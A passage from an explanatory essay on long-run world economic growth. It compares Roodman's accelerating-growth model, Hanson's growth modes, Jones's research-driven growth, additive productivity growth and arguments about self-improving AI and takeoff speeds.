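When fitted to the whole series, including the Industrial Revolution, the equation appears to match growth from 1700 to 1820 very well. The version fitted only to earlier data did much worse, so a good fit after the event can hide a break that nobody could have predicted from the trend. In the other rows, the equation's predicted growth is too slow from 1820 until about 1970 and then increasingly too fast, because a single exponent for twelve thousand years averages over both a surge and a slowdown.

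The recent shortfall may also be more serious than the percentiles suggest. To keep the mathematics solvable, Roodman had to make the size of the shocks depend on the level of output, and he warns that this could misstate how random history has been. With his fitted values, a typical shock in a single year is now about 10% of world output, yet annual growth between 1951 and 2019 never went below −0.7% or above 7.3%. Because the model allows for such large swings, growth several percentage points below its prediction counts as ordinary chance variation.

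### Instability or a forecast

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite in 2047. He built the model as what psychologists call an outside view, a prediction from the general historical record that ignores the particulars of the present. He meant it to challenge the usual inside view, in which population levels off, poor countries finish catching up and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He thinks a forecaster should consider both views without automatically favoring either.

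He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Growth could surge again, and he considers AI the most likely cause. The economy could also collapse, if growth destroys something it depends on. The model fixes the share of output that goes into each input, but people would change their behaviour as an explosion or a collapse approached. This is another reason to use the model for the direction of change and not for dates. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he can't tell whether the recent one is permanent or will last a century.

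That reading is reasonable. The theory gives good reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of an economy, but the fitted model adds less support because it fails in the two centuries with the best data.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined the model for the same grant-maker and decided not to trust its dates. The model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year with growth above 30%, and an 80% chance that this year falls between 2034 and 2065. His main objection is that the feedback depends on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in developed countries around 1880. Roodman's fitted equation doesn't include population, but the theory behind it does, and Davidson finds that with realistic numbers the other inputs are too weak to keep growth accelerating by themselves.

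He would take the model seriously again if machines could replace human workers, because extra output could then buy extra labour. The model's dates assume that this feedback is already working, so we can't use them to predict when a new technology such as AI will restore it.

Davidson's second objection is that the model predicts growth from the level of output alone, without taking the current growth rate into account. At the 2019 level of output, it predicts growth of about 7% a year, twice the average of the previous two decades. This matters because, with B at 0.55, the growth equation puts the singularity about 26 years away at 7% growth but 52 years away at 3.5%. Davidson built a version that keeps the historical tendency to accelerate but starts from 3.5%, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years, to around the 2080s. Based on the historical record alone, he gives this version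 more weight than Roodman's.

Davidson thinks the loop between people and ideas probably did a lot to speed up growth over the long run. But he counts the model's poor predictions for the nineteenth century as evidence that something else changed around the Industrial Revolution and caused a sudden rise in growth that the model's smooth curve leaves out.

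## The view that growth jumped between distinct modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats sudden rises like the one Davidson suspects as central to economic history. He divides that history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. In the growth equation, B is zero within each mode, and growth accelerates only in the transitions between them.

Historians had long divided the past into such stages, but in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) said he knew of nobody who had formally fitted them to data. According to Open Philanthropy, he was also the first to study output instead of population over so long a period. He revised the paper several times, and the May 2000 version contains two fits to the same series.

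### Two million years of output

The series has 54 figures for world output from 2 million BCE to 2000, measured as the number of people that output could support at subsistence level. Most of the figures come from Brad De Long, who estimated ancient output from population. For years before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced De Long's figures, which rested on one forty-year-old set of speculations, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE.

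Those few early figures largely determine the hunting mode. Growth from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive in 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson's first fit also gives 230,000 years, so the fit adds little to a straight line between two rough estimates. The geneticists he relied on said only that they could not reject exponential growth over this period, which does not show that growth was exponential.

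The modern end of the series has a different problem, because its growth depends partly on an adjustment for new goods. De Long (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the rise in output per person since then by four, which he called "somewhat arbitrary", and also published a series without the multiplier. Hanson used the series with it, which adds two doublings, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year spread evenly over two centuries. In Hanson's series, output rises 37-fold during the twentieth century. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI Thats Not So Bullish* quotes a figure from The Economist of 2.8% a year, which implies a 16-fold rise over a century.

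### Two ways of combining the modes

Hanson's first model adds up several exponential terms. Each grows at its own constant rate, and a faster one eventually overtakes a slower one that started larger. Four terms fit the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

The second model has three terms and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

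| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, adjustable transitions | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear name | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because a simple sum would otherwise move from farming to industry too abruptly, and without it the fit was visibly much worse. In the second model he therefore replaced addition with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

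output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. When a is very large, output equals whichever term is larger, so growth switches at once. When a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is

new^a / (old^a + new^a)

Suppose the new term is twice as large as the old one. Ordinary addition gives the new mode a weight of two-thirds. Hanson's estimate for the farming transition, a = 2.4, gives it a weight of 84%, while his estimate for industry, a = 0.094, gives it only 52%.

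These parameters also imply how long each transition lasts. Counting from a weight of 10% to 90%, farming took over in about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of output's doubling time under hunting. The transition to industry takes about 430 years, from the early nineteenth century to the 2230s, which is nearly half of output's doubling time under farming. Hanson explains the difference by how the modes interact. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farming.

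In the second model, industry overtakes the older economy only in about 2020. The programmer Hal Finney told Hanson in March 2000 that he had at first thought the date was a misprint. The date implies that much of the twentieth century's non-farming economy belonged to the "old" mode, and that world economic growth was still accelerating. In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson put the current doubling time at about 15 years and said it was slowly approaching six.

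That has not happened. Hanson's published parameters imply growth of about 5.5% a year in the 2010s, but Roodman's series shows 3.5%. Allowing 0.7 points for new goods still leaves a gap of more than one point. The simple sum does better, since a 15-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year. Both come closer than Roodman's fitted equation, which gives 7.1%. The steadiness of recent growth is therefore a point in favour of distinct modes, but counts against the version Hanson preferred.

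### How a small sector takes over

In the simple sum, a new mode can exist for a long time before it is noticeable in the total. For example, one sector might make up 1% of output and double every two years while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 11% | 7.3% |
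| 12 | 31% | 15.0% |
| 16 | 62% | 26.7% |
| 20 | 85% | 35.7% |

The fast sector grows by 41% a year throughout. Twenty years before the table starts, it was less than 0.002% of output and raised total growth by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An economist who looked only at total output would have seen steady growth for decades, then a transition that took about ten years.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gives a similar example in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, in which an automated sector doubles every one or two years. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth. He still doubts that the takeoff would be very fast, partly because automated work and other work depend on each other.

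A business that sells to the rest of the economy cannot outgrow its customers for long, and Hanson accepts that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, a new process changes the economy so much that everything else starts to grow at the new rate.

If the account is right, something should have been growing at the industrial rate well before industry dominated. Hanson's candidate is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every ten. He suggests the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas farming had relied on seeds and tools passing from place to place. He calls this evidence weak, and it is, because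 so many things can be counted that some were bound to double at about the right pace.

The sum does not explain how a mode begins. If the industry term halves every 15 years as we go back from 1903, it falls below one person's subsistence income some time in the fifteenth century, so it cannot describe anything real before then. Hanson therefore suggests that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a threshold of size, density or technology. Alternatively, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode, so a discovery becomes more likely as output rises. Either version brings back positive feedback from the size of the economy, but only at the transitions.

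### A next mode measured in weeks

To project the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry by about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the version with adjustable transitions, output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. For a third comparison, he used the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record. Output under hunting doubled about 150 times as fast.

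Dividing industry's 6.3 years by these three numbers gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about 6% (from 5% to 5.3%, say). By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BCE and 2040.

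To estimate the date, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode. The estimate depends heavily on which model he used and which doublings he counted.

| Model and measure | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, doublings that each mode added | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Adjustable transitions, doublings that each mode added | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
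| Adjustable transitions, doublings of a mode's own term while it was largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed when Hanson published them, and no transition had come. The next is 2032. Steady growth in 2026 does not rule out a transition then, because a sector that doubles every few weeks could go from too small to notice to dominant within a few years. But economists who study the near future mostly expect something far slower. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to explode. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), cites the AI company Anthropic's most extreme scenario, growth of 15.4% a year. At that rate, output would double in a little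 under five years, more than a hundred times as long as 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's projection changed considerably between 1998 and 2000. When he announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he projected a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. In the May 2000 paper, he projected a doubling time of weeks and a transition within the next century. In the abstract of the October 2000 revision, he kept the three modes, each about a hundred times faster than the one before, but described the next doubling time as "measured in days". He also wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode, whereas in May he had found the conclusion hard to escape.

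He restated the view in March 2023 in *AI Risk Again*. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "in the next few centuries" that would last roughly a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster. He thinks the most likely cause is an economy dominated by AI, and notes that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. He expects large parts of the world to speed up together, as he thinks they did in earlier transitions, and considers it implausible that one small project would race ahead of everyone else.

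The longer doubling time is easier to defend than the 2000 estimate of weeks, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, faster than the world economy has ever grown. In recent decades the economy has doubled roughly every 20 years, which makes industrial growth only about 45 times as fast as growth under farming. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months, and one as large as the move from hunting to farming would cut it to about four weeks.

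### What the fit is worth

Hanson tested his method by fitting the models to figures up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise in output, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The version with adjustable transitions predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put industry's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

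This is a respectable result, but the test was easier than it looks. Hanson had already seen the twentieth century when he decided how many terms to use. The industrial mode was also well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model can extend a mode already present in its data. A forecaster with data only from before a transition would have extended the old mode, and forecasters today are in the same position before the next transition.

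The small average error is also less impressive because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while the growth equation has three: the starting level, s and B. A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits more closely, whatever produced the data. Christiano reports that he tried fitting unrelated curves, joined together, to the output of random models in which growth accelerates continuously. The fits looked fine, even though the models had no breaks. He and Ben Garfinkel, the essay's author, still disagree about how much weight to give simplicity.

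In a comment on the same essay, Roodman objects that Hanson's paper has no model of its errors. Without one, he argues, every curve fits the data, even the Manhattan skyline, because we can attribute any mismatch to chance. Hanson mentions that his largest errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so errors in the same direction probably come in runs, as they do in Roodman's own model. But Roodman could test for this only because he had specified what the errors should look like.

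A more basic difficulty is that there are only two economic transitions to learn from. Hanson adds brain growth as a third comparison, though he concedes that a bigger brain is not obviously a larger output. The three comparisons give similar values for the next doubling time, and he calls the estimate "remarkably precise". But even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the last three, as he assumes, it has an even chance of falling outside their range. The range also depends on how we divide up history. Including the 58-year term splits the move from farming to industry into two smaller steps, of about 15-fold and fourfold, and the next doubling time could then be one year or four.

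Garfinkel draws a more modest conclusion from the same small sample. If the growth rate has jumped twice, he thinks the chance that it will jump at least once more is above one-half, though the exact figure depends on starting assumptions. This estimate does not include timing or speed. He also doubts that growth within each era was cleanly exponential, and thinks it was more likely a mess, with each way of life setting a rough ceiling on how fast output could grow. People who moved around could not accumulate much property, for instance, while farmers could add draught animals and cleared land. With such ceilings, there would still be distinct eras, but not the constant growth rates that Hanson's calculations depend on.

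Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but he wants an equation that would produce them. In Kremer's model, the current population and technology determine how fast both will change, whereas in Hanson's fits, growth depends on the date, and each new mode arrives because the formula already contains it. Taken literally, this means that the seeds of every later revolution were present 2 million years ago. The threshold idea could provide the missing mechanism, but it would need to specify what the thresholds are and why the economy crosses them when it does. Theories of the Industrial Revolution try to explain this for one transition, but a general rule would also have to cover the transition to farming.

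Roodman points out that the mode view also leads to a singularity if the pattern continues. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, the mode after industry would double output every 15 days, compared with industry's 6.3 years, and last about four months. The one after that would last 20 hours, and the next about eight minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into little more than four months, for the same reason that infinitely many doublings fit into a century when B is 1.

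Hanson's steps imply a feedback exponent, B, of about 0.9, well above Roodman's 0.55. This is the number of times the growth rate doubled at each transition, divided by the number of times output doubled in the era before it. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. For farming, the figures were 7.6 and 7.2. Over the very long run, then, Hanson's history is hyperbolic growth in steps. A forecaster who believes in it has at least as much reason to expect a future acceleration as one who believes in smooth acceleration, but less reason to expect to see it coming in the figures for total output.

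Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series of modes. He expects growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, although in 2023 he still thought that one further, even faster mode might plausibly follow within a year or two.

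## The view that the feedback has weakened

World output has grown more slowly since the 1960s, which we would not expect from either an accelerating curve or a new growth mode. A simple explanation is that extra output no longer produces extra people, which is also the basis of Davidson's objection to Roodman's model.

### The demographic transition

The demographic transition broke the Malthusian link between output and population, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, rather than more. Death rates usually fall first. Parents keep having large families for another generation or two, so population growth speeds up until birth rates fall as well. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) describes a decline from four or five children per woman to three, then two, and now fewer than two in many countries.

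World population grew by about 0.3% a year in the early eighteenth century, 0.8% a year in the first half of the twentieth, and 2.1% at its peak in 1968. It now grows by a little under 1% a year. Population growth has been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965 and in low-income countries since 1990.

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was 2.5 for the world but 1.7 for high-income countries. In 2019 the United Nations expected world population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. By 2024 it expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slow decline.

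In Kremer's general rule, technology grows at the rate g × P^λ / A^β, where P is population and A is technology. Once richer people stop having more children, better technology no longer raises population. Technology then affects its own growth rate only through A^β, so its feedback exponent is −β. The feedback has gone from positive to negative, even though people are as inventive as before.

Income per person in the leading economies has nevertheless kept growing. In the United States it has risen by around 2% a year for 150 years (the Cato Institute gives an average of 1.96% for 1870 to 2010). If income per person grew by 2% a year everywhere and population stopped growing, world output would also grow by 2% a year, without accelerating, though even that rate may not last.

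### The growth of research sets the pace

Jones's equation is Kremer's rule with research effort, L, in place of the whole population:

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side stays the same from year to year. L^λ grows λ times as fast as research effort, and A^β grows β times as fast as technology. These must cancel out, which gives

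growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1. Technology growth then settles at 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. If technology were growing by 2% a year, A^β would be rising by 6.2%, faster than research effort, so growth would slow. If it were growing by less than 1.3%, growth would speed up.

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In this example it is 0.32, so each doubling of technology takes about three doublings of effort.

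If research effort stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. Its growth rate falls from 1.3% a year to 0.65% after 25 years and 0.26% after a century. This path follows the general growth equation with B = −3.1.

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, but not forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. In the very long run, population growth therefore determines how fast technology improves. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

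### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper divides the growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this ratio would stay constant, and doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

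In the United States, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. The growth produced by each researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41.

The same pattern appears in individual technologies. The table gives β for three cases, assuming λ = 1. The last column shows how much research effort has to rise with each doubling of the technology to keep the technology growing at the same rate.

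| Case | β | Rise in effort per doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15-fold |
| Whole US economy | about 3 | about 8-fold |
| Corn and soybeans | 6–7 | 64-fold to 128-fold |

Chips are the best-known case, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for four decades. By the end, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips have the lowest β in the table, because each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Those increases compounded over about twenty doublings, so ideas for better chips got harder to find quickly per year.

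Bloom and colleagues also studied cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of individual firms. They found β above zero in almost every case. The individual cases help answer an older objection, that a growing economy has to spread its researchers more thinly over more products. If that were the whole explanation, research effort on any one product would have stayed about the same, but for chips it rose 18-fold.

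The true increase in effort is less certain. Research budgets leave out much of the work of inventing things, such as starting a new kind of business. If formal research partly replaced informal tinkering, total effort rose by less than measured effort, and β is smaller. But only a very large error would bring β down to zero, because measured effort rose 23-fold with no increase in growth.

### Sources of growth that run out

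American income grew by 2% a year while population grew by about 1%, which may seem odd if research effort is what matters in the long run. Jones explains the difference by dividing growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
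| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Every source except the last has a limit. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but the shares of young Americans finishing high school and college have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took jobs. Removing barriers that keep talented people out of suitable work raises output, but a country can remove each barrier only once. Once these gains run out, growth in income per person falls to 0.3% a year.

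The 0.3% figure is rough. Jones assumed that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises income by a third of a percent, and attributed any growth in ideas that population could not explain to the rising share of researchers. A different assumption would move growth between these two rows. The estimated contribution from better use of people and resources is also tentative. The case for an eventual slowdown is stronger than the case for 0.3%, because it depends only on the fact that shares cannot rise for ever.

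A slowdown in research may already have begun. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, but only 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If these declines are permanent, long-run growth falls in the same proportion, by about a third. When China and Russia are included, however, the rate fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%. The severity of the slowdown therefore depends on how much of China's research produces new ideas and how much helps the country catch up with existing ones.

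Productivity growth also slowed. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.6% a year from 1996 to 2005 but only 1.0% from 2006 to 2017. In Britain the rate fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, and in France, Germany and Japan it fell by about half or more. American productivity growth then recovered to nearly 2% a year between late 2019 and mid-2025, which is no faster than its long-run average. A few good years aren't enough to show whether the trend has changed.

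How quickly growth would fall depends mainly on β. Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year, but research effort can sustain only 1%. Growth would fall halfway to the lower rate in 14 years if β were 3, but would take about two centuries if β were 0.2, as it is for chips. β is higher in most of the economy than in chips, so a one-off increase in the share of people doing research would probably speed up growth for decades at most.

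### What happens if the population shrinks

A constant number of researchers can keep improving technology forever, though more and more slowly, but a shrinking number cannot. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research will add up to only about a hundred years of work at today's level.

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and technology initially growing at 1.3% a year, technology would level off at about 1.68 times its starting level. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at about 3.7 times its starting level. In both cases, income per person stops rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

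Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". A family would hardly notice the difference between an average of 1.9 children per couple and 2.2, but in his model incomes eventually stagnate at 1.9 and grow for ever at 2.2.

This result is about the very long run, and the world has far more potential researchers than it uses. Fewer than 10 million people work full-time in research, or one or two in every thousand. If China, India and other countries develop enough to raise the number sevenfold, income would eventually be 1.9 times as high as otherwise. Jones estimates that a threefold to sevenfold rise could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over the next century, if half the effect came within that time.

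Women are another large source of potential inventors. They made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could raise economic growth by as much as 0.3 percentage points a year over a century. These gains could offset much of the effect of slower population growth for several generations, but they would not restore the old feedback loop, because each is also a one-off. AI that could do research would be different, since people could keep making more of it.

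### Growth by constant amounts

Bloom and his colleagues count it as a decline when a given number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on their paper asks why constant percentages should be the benchmark. Perhaps an invention adds the same amount to what we can do, whatever the starting level.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They study total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If we set American productivity in 1947 at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled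 to 2, so the same 0.025 was only 1.25%, and after 60 years it was 1%. On this account, productivity in recent decades fell short of economists' expectations because they were extending an exponential curve, not because anything went wrong with productivity.

The simplest test uses American figures from 1947 to 1983 to forecast the years up to 2019. The exponential forecast ends up far too high, while the additive one, which adds a constant amount each year, stays close to the actual figures.

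For a more demanding test, the three economists went back to 1890 and let the trend in each model change over time. At each date they forecast productivity ten years ahead, using only earlier figures to estimate the trend. They started with 90% of the weight on the exponential model, then shifted weight towards whichever model had given the actual outcome a higher probability. The exponential model kept most of the weight until the 1970s, when the additive model overtook it. By 2022 the additive model had nearly all the weight. Its typical forecast error was about a third smaller than the exponential model's.

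The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries with figures from 1950 onwards. Even in Taiwan, productivity rose in a nearly straight line during decades of very fast catch-up. Professional forecasters seem to have noticed the pattern too, because their ten-year forecasts since 1992 look more like the additive model than the exponential one.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, tested whether exponential growth could have produced the same result by chance. He simulated 5,000 histories of exponential growth, each as long and as volatile as the postwar American record. On a simpler test, the additive model beat the exponential model by as much as it does in the real data in only about 2% of the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow.

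These results are good evidence against growth at a constant percentage, but weaker evidence for the additive model in particular. Average growth stays the same in the simulations, whereas in Charles Jones's account percentage growth falls because education and the share of researchers stop rising. A model that predicted such a decline might do as well as the additive one. Callum Jones and colleagues also accept that they could not reject models in which productivity curves upwards only slightly.

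The additive pattern also does not explain why research effort had to rise so much. In Charles Jones's equation, β would be 1 if a constant number of researchers added a constant amount each year. His estimate is closer to 3 because the measured number of researchers rose many times over. By his figures, even constant additions are getting harder. Callum Jones and his colleagues reply that research statistics cover only a fraction of innovation, and that estimates based on them are unstable.

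The yearly addition has also changed over time. Around 1930 it roughly tripled in the United States, from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1. Neither model predicted this. Using British income per person since 1500, Philippon finds two earlier breaks, around 1650 and 1830. Income rises in a straight line within each period, so B is −1, and the yearly addition increases only at the breaks. This resembles Hanson's history, but with straight lines instead of exponentials. It implies that percentage growth will keep slowing unless there is another break, but it cannot predict whether or when one will come.

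Living standards could still rise by larger amounts each year in the additive model, because more productive economies also accumulate more capital. But the percentage growth rate would slowly approach zero.

### Why steady growth is still a puzzle

Output can accelerate despite falling returns to research. In Roodman's model, a larger economy can increase its research budget fast enough to offset them, as long as population responds to output. But in Kremer's simple loop, where extra output only increases population, B is λ − β/3. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, B is just below zero, so output would not accelerate. Falling research returns are therefore compatible with past acceleration, but that is no reason to expect acceleration today, when richer people have fewer children.

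Roodman's other reply is harder to answer. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person grew steadily over that period, by an average of 1.7% a year. If population growth is the ultimate source of income growth, we would expect income growth to have fallen too.

Charles Jones partly answers this by pointing out that Americans use ideas from all over the world, so American population growth is the wrong number to look at. More schooling and a rising share of researchers also kept growth above its long-run rate. But his answer relies on a coincidence, because nothing in the model makes several trends with different causes add up to about the same growth rate for generation after generation.

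Other explanations of steady growth need equally convenient assumptions. Some older models set β at exactly zero, which the evidence on research contradicts. Others rely on each generation becoming better educated than the last. This produces steady growth only if a child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill learns twice as much in every hour of school, and there is essentially no evidence for this. Population is a more natural source of exponential growth, since twice as many people can have twice as many children, but population growth is also the part that has slowed most. Roodman therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the beginning of a long slowdown.

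Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, explains how growth could be steady without the exact balance that Roodman finds so implausible. In his model, the economy introduces the same number of new goods every year, and the price and sales of each good follow a typical life cycle. National accounts can then show positive percentage growth in the long run, even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. This measured growth is closely related to how much better off people are in money terms, so it is not just a statistical illusion. If Horii is right, two centuries of steady growth are less of a reason to expect the economy to speed up or collapse.

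## The view that a self-improving technology could break the trend suddenly

In every model so far, people do the research. Their numbers, tools and schooling change, but their brains stay much the same. A machine that could do research would remove that constant, and if it could also improve itself, past growth rates might be of little use in predicting future ones.

### Machines that design machines

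The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good therefore called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make". Its successors could do the same, and he argued that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

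This reasoning implies that each machine could improve on the one before, but it doesn't establish by how much or how quickly, so Good's description fits both a sequence that levels off and one that explodes. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% better still, then 2.5%, and so on, no later machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If instead every generation gains 10% and takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, and the first takes a year, infinitely many generations fit into ten years and capability grows without limit in that time.

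Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason to distrust earlier growth rates in particular. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after machines became far more intelligent than people. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a million times as fast as humans, so that they do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

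If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. In practice they would also have to wait for experiments and factories, so the time needed could be much closer to 18 months. But the 18-month figure comes from human engineers thinking at human speed, and there is no obvious reason for it to hold once that changes.

### Brains and thresholds

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the evolution of the human brain. In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference, but the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships.

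Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that a small change to a limited mind can produce one that copes with a vast range of new problems. Early humans evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, yet much the same brains later built nuclear power plants, a task they had not evolved for. Natural selection changes only a few genes at a time. AI developers might come across a similar change, and unlike evolution, they could immediately run the result on a hundred times as much hardware.

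This is good evidence that ability can rise suddenly relative to design effort, but weaker evidence about how fast the economy would change. In Hanson's series, output took about 230,000 years to double under hunting, so the largest effects of human brains came very long after the brains themselves. Yudkowsky answers that even the 10,000 years since farming began are very short by evolution's standards, and that an AI could go through the equivalent stage in a month or an hour. This assumes that AI development would speed up in the same proportion.

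He compares the threshold for self-improvement to the one in a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. A tiny change in this factor can make an enormous difference. If we start with a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after ten thousand generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion.

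How sudden this looks depends on the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in 693 generations. That is under a second if each generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but about seven centuries if each lasts a year. An AI that had to build a new chip factory for every round of improvement could cross the threshold without any dramatic change for years.

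Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that the comparison works at all. A reactor's chain reaction dies out below the threshold because it loses neutrons, but an AI would not lose its earlier improvements, so any AI that can keep finding new ones would keep getting better. Its pace would depend on whether it becomes more capable faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

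### Tools have always improved tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book collecting the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson accepted that growth could become extremely fast, and the next growth mode he described would double output in months or weeks. But he doubted that one small project could grow that fast by itself while the rest of the world carried on as before.

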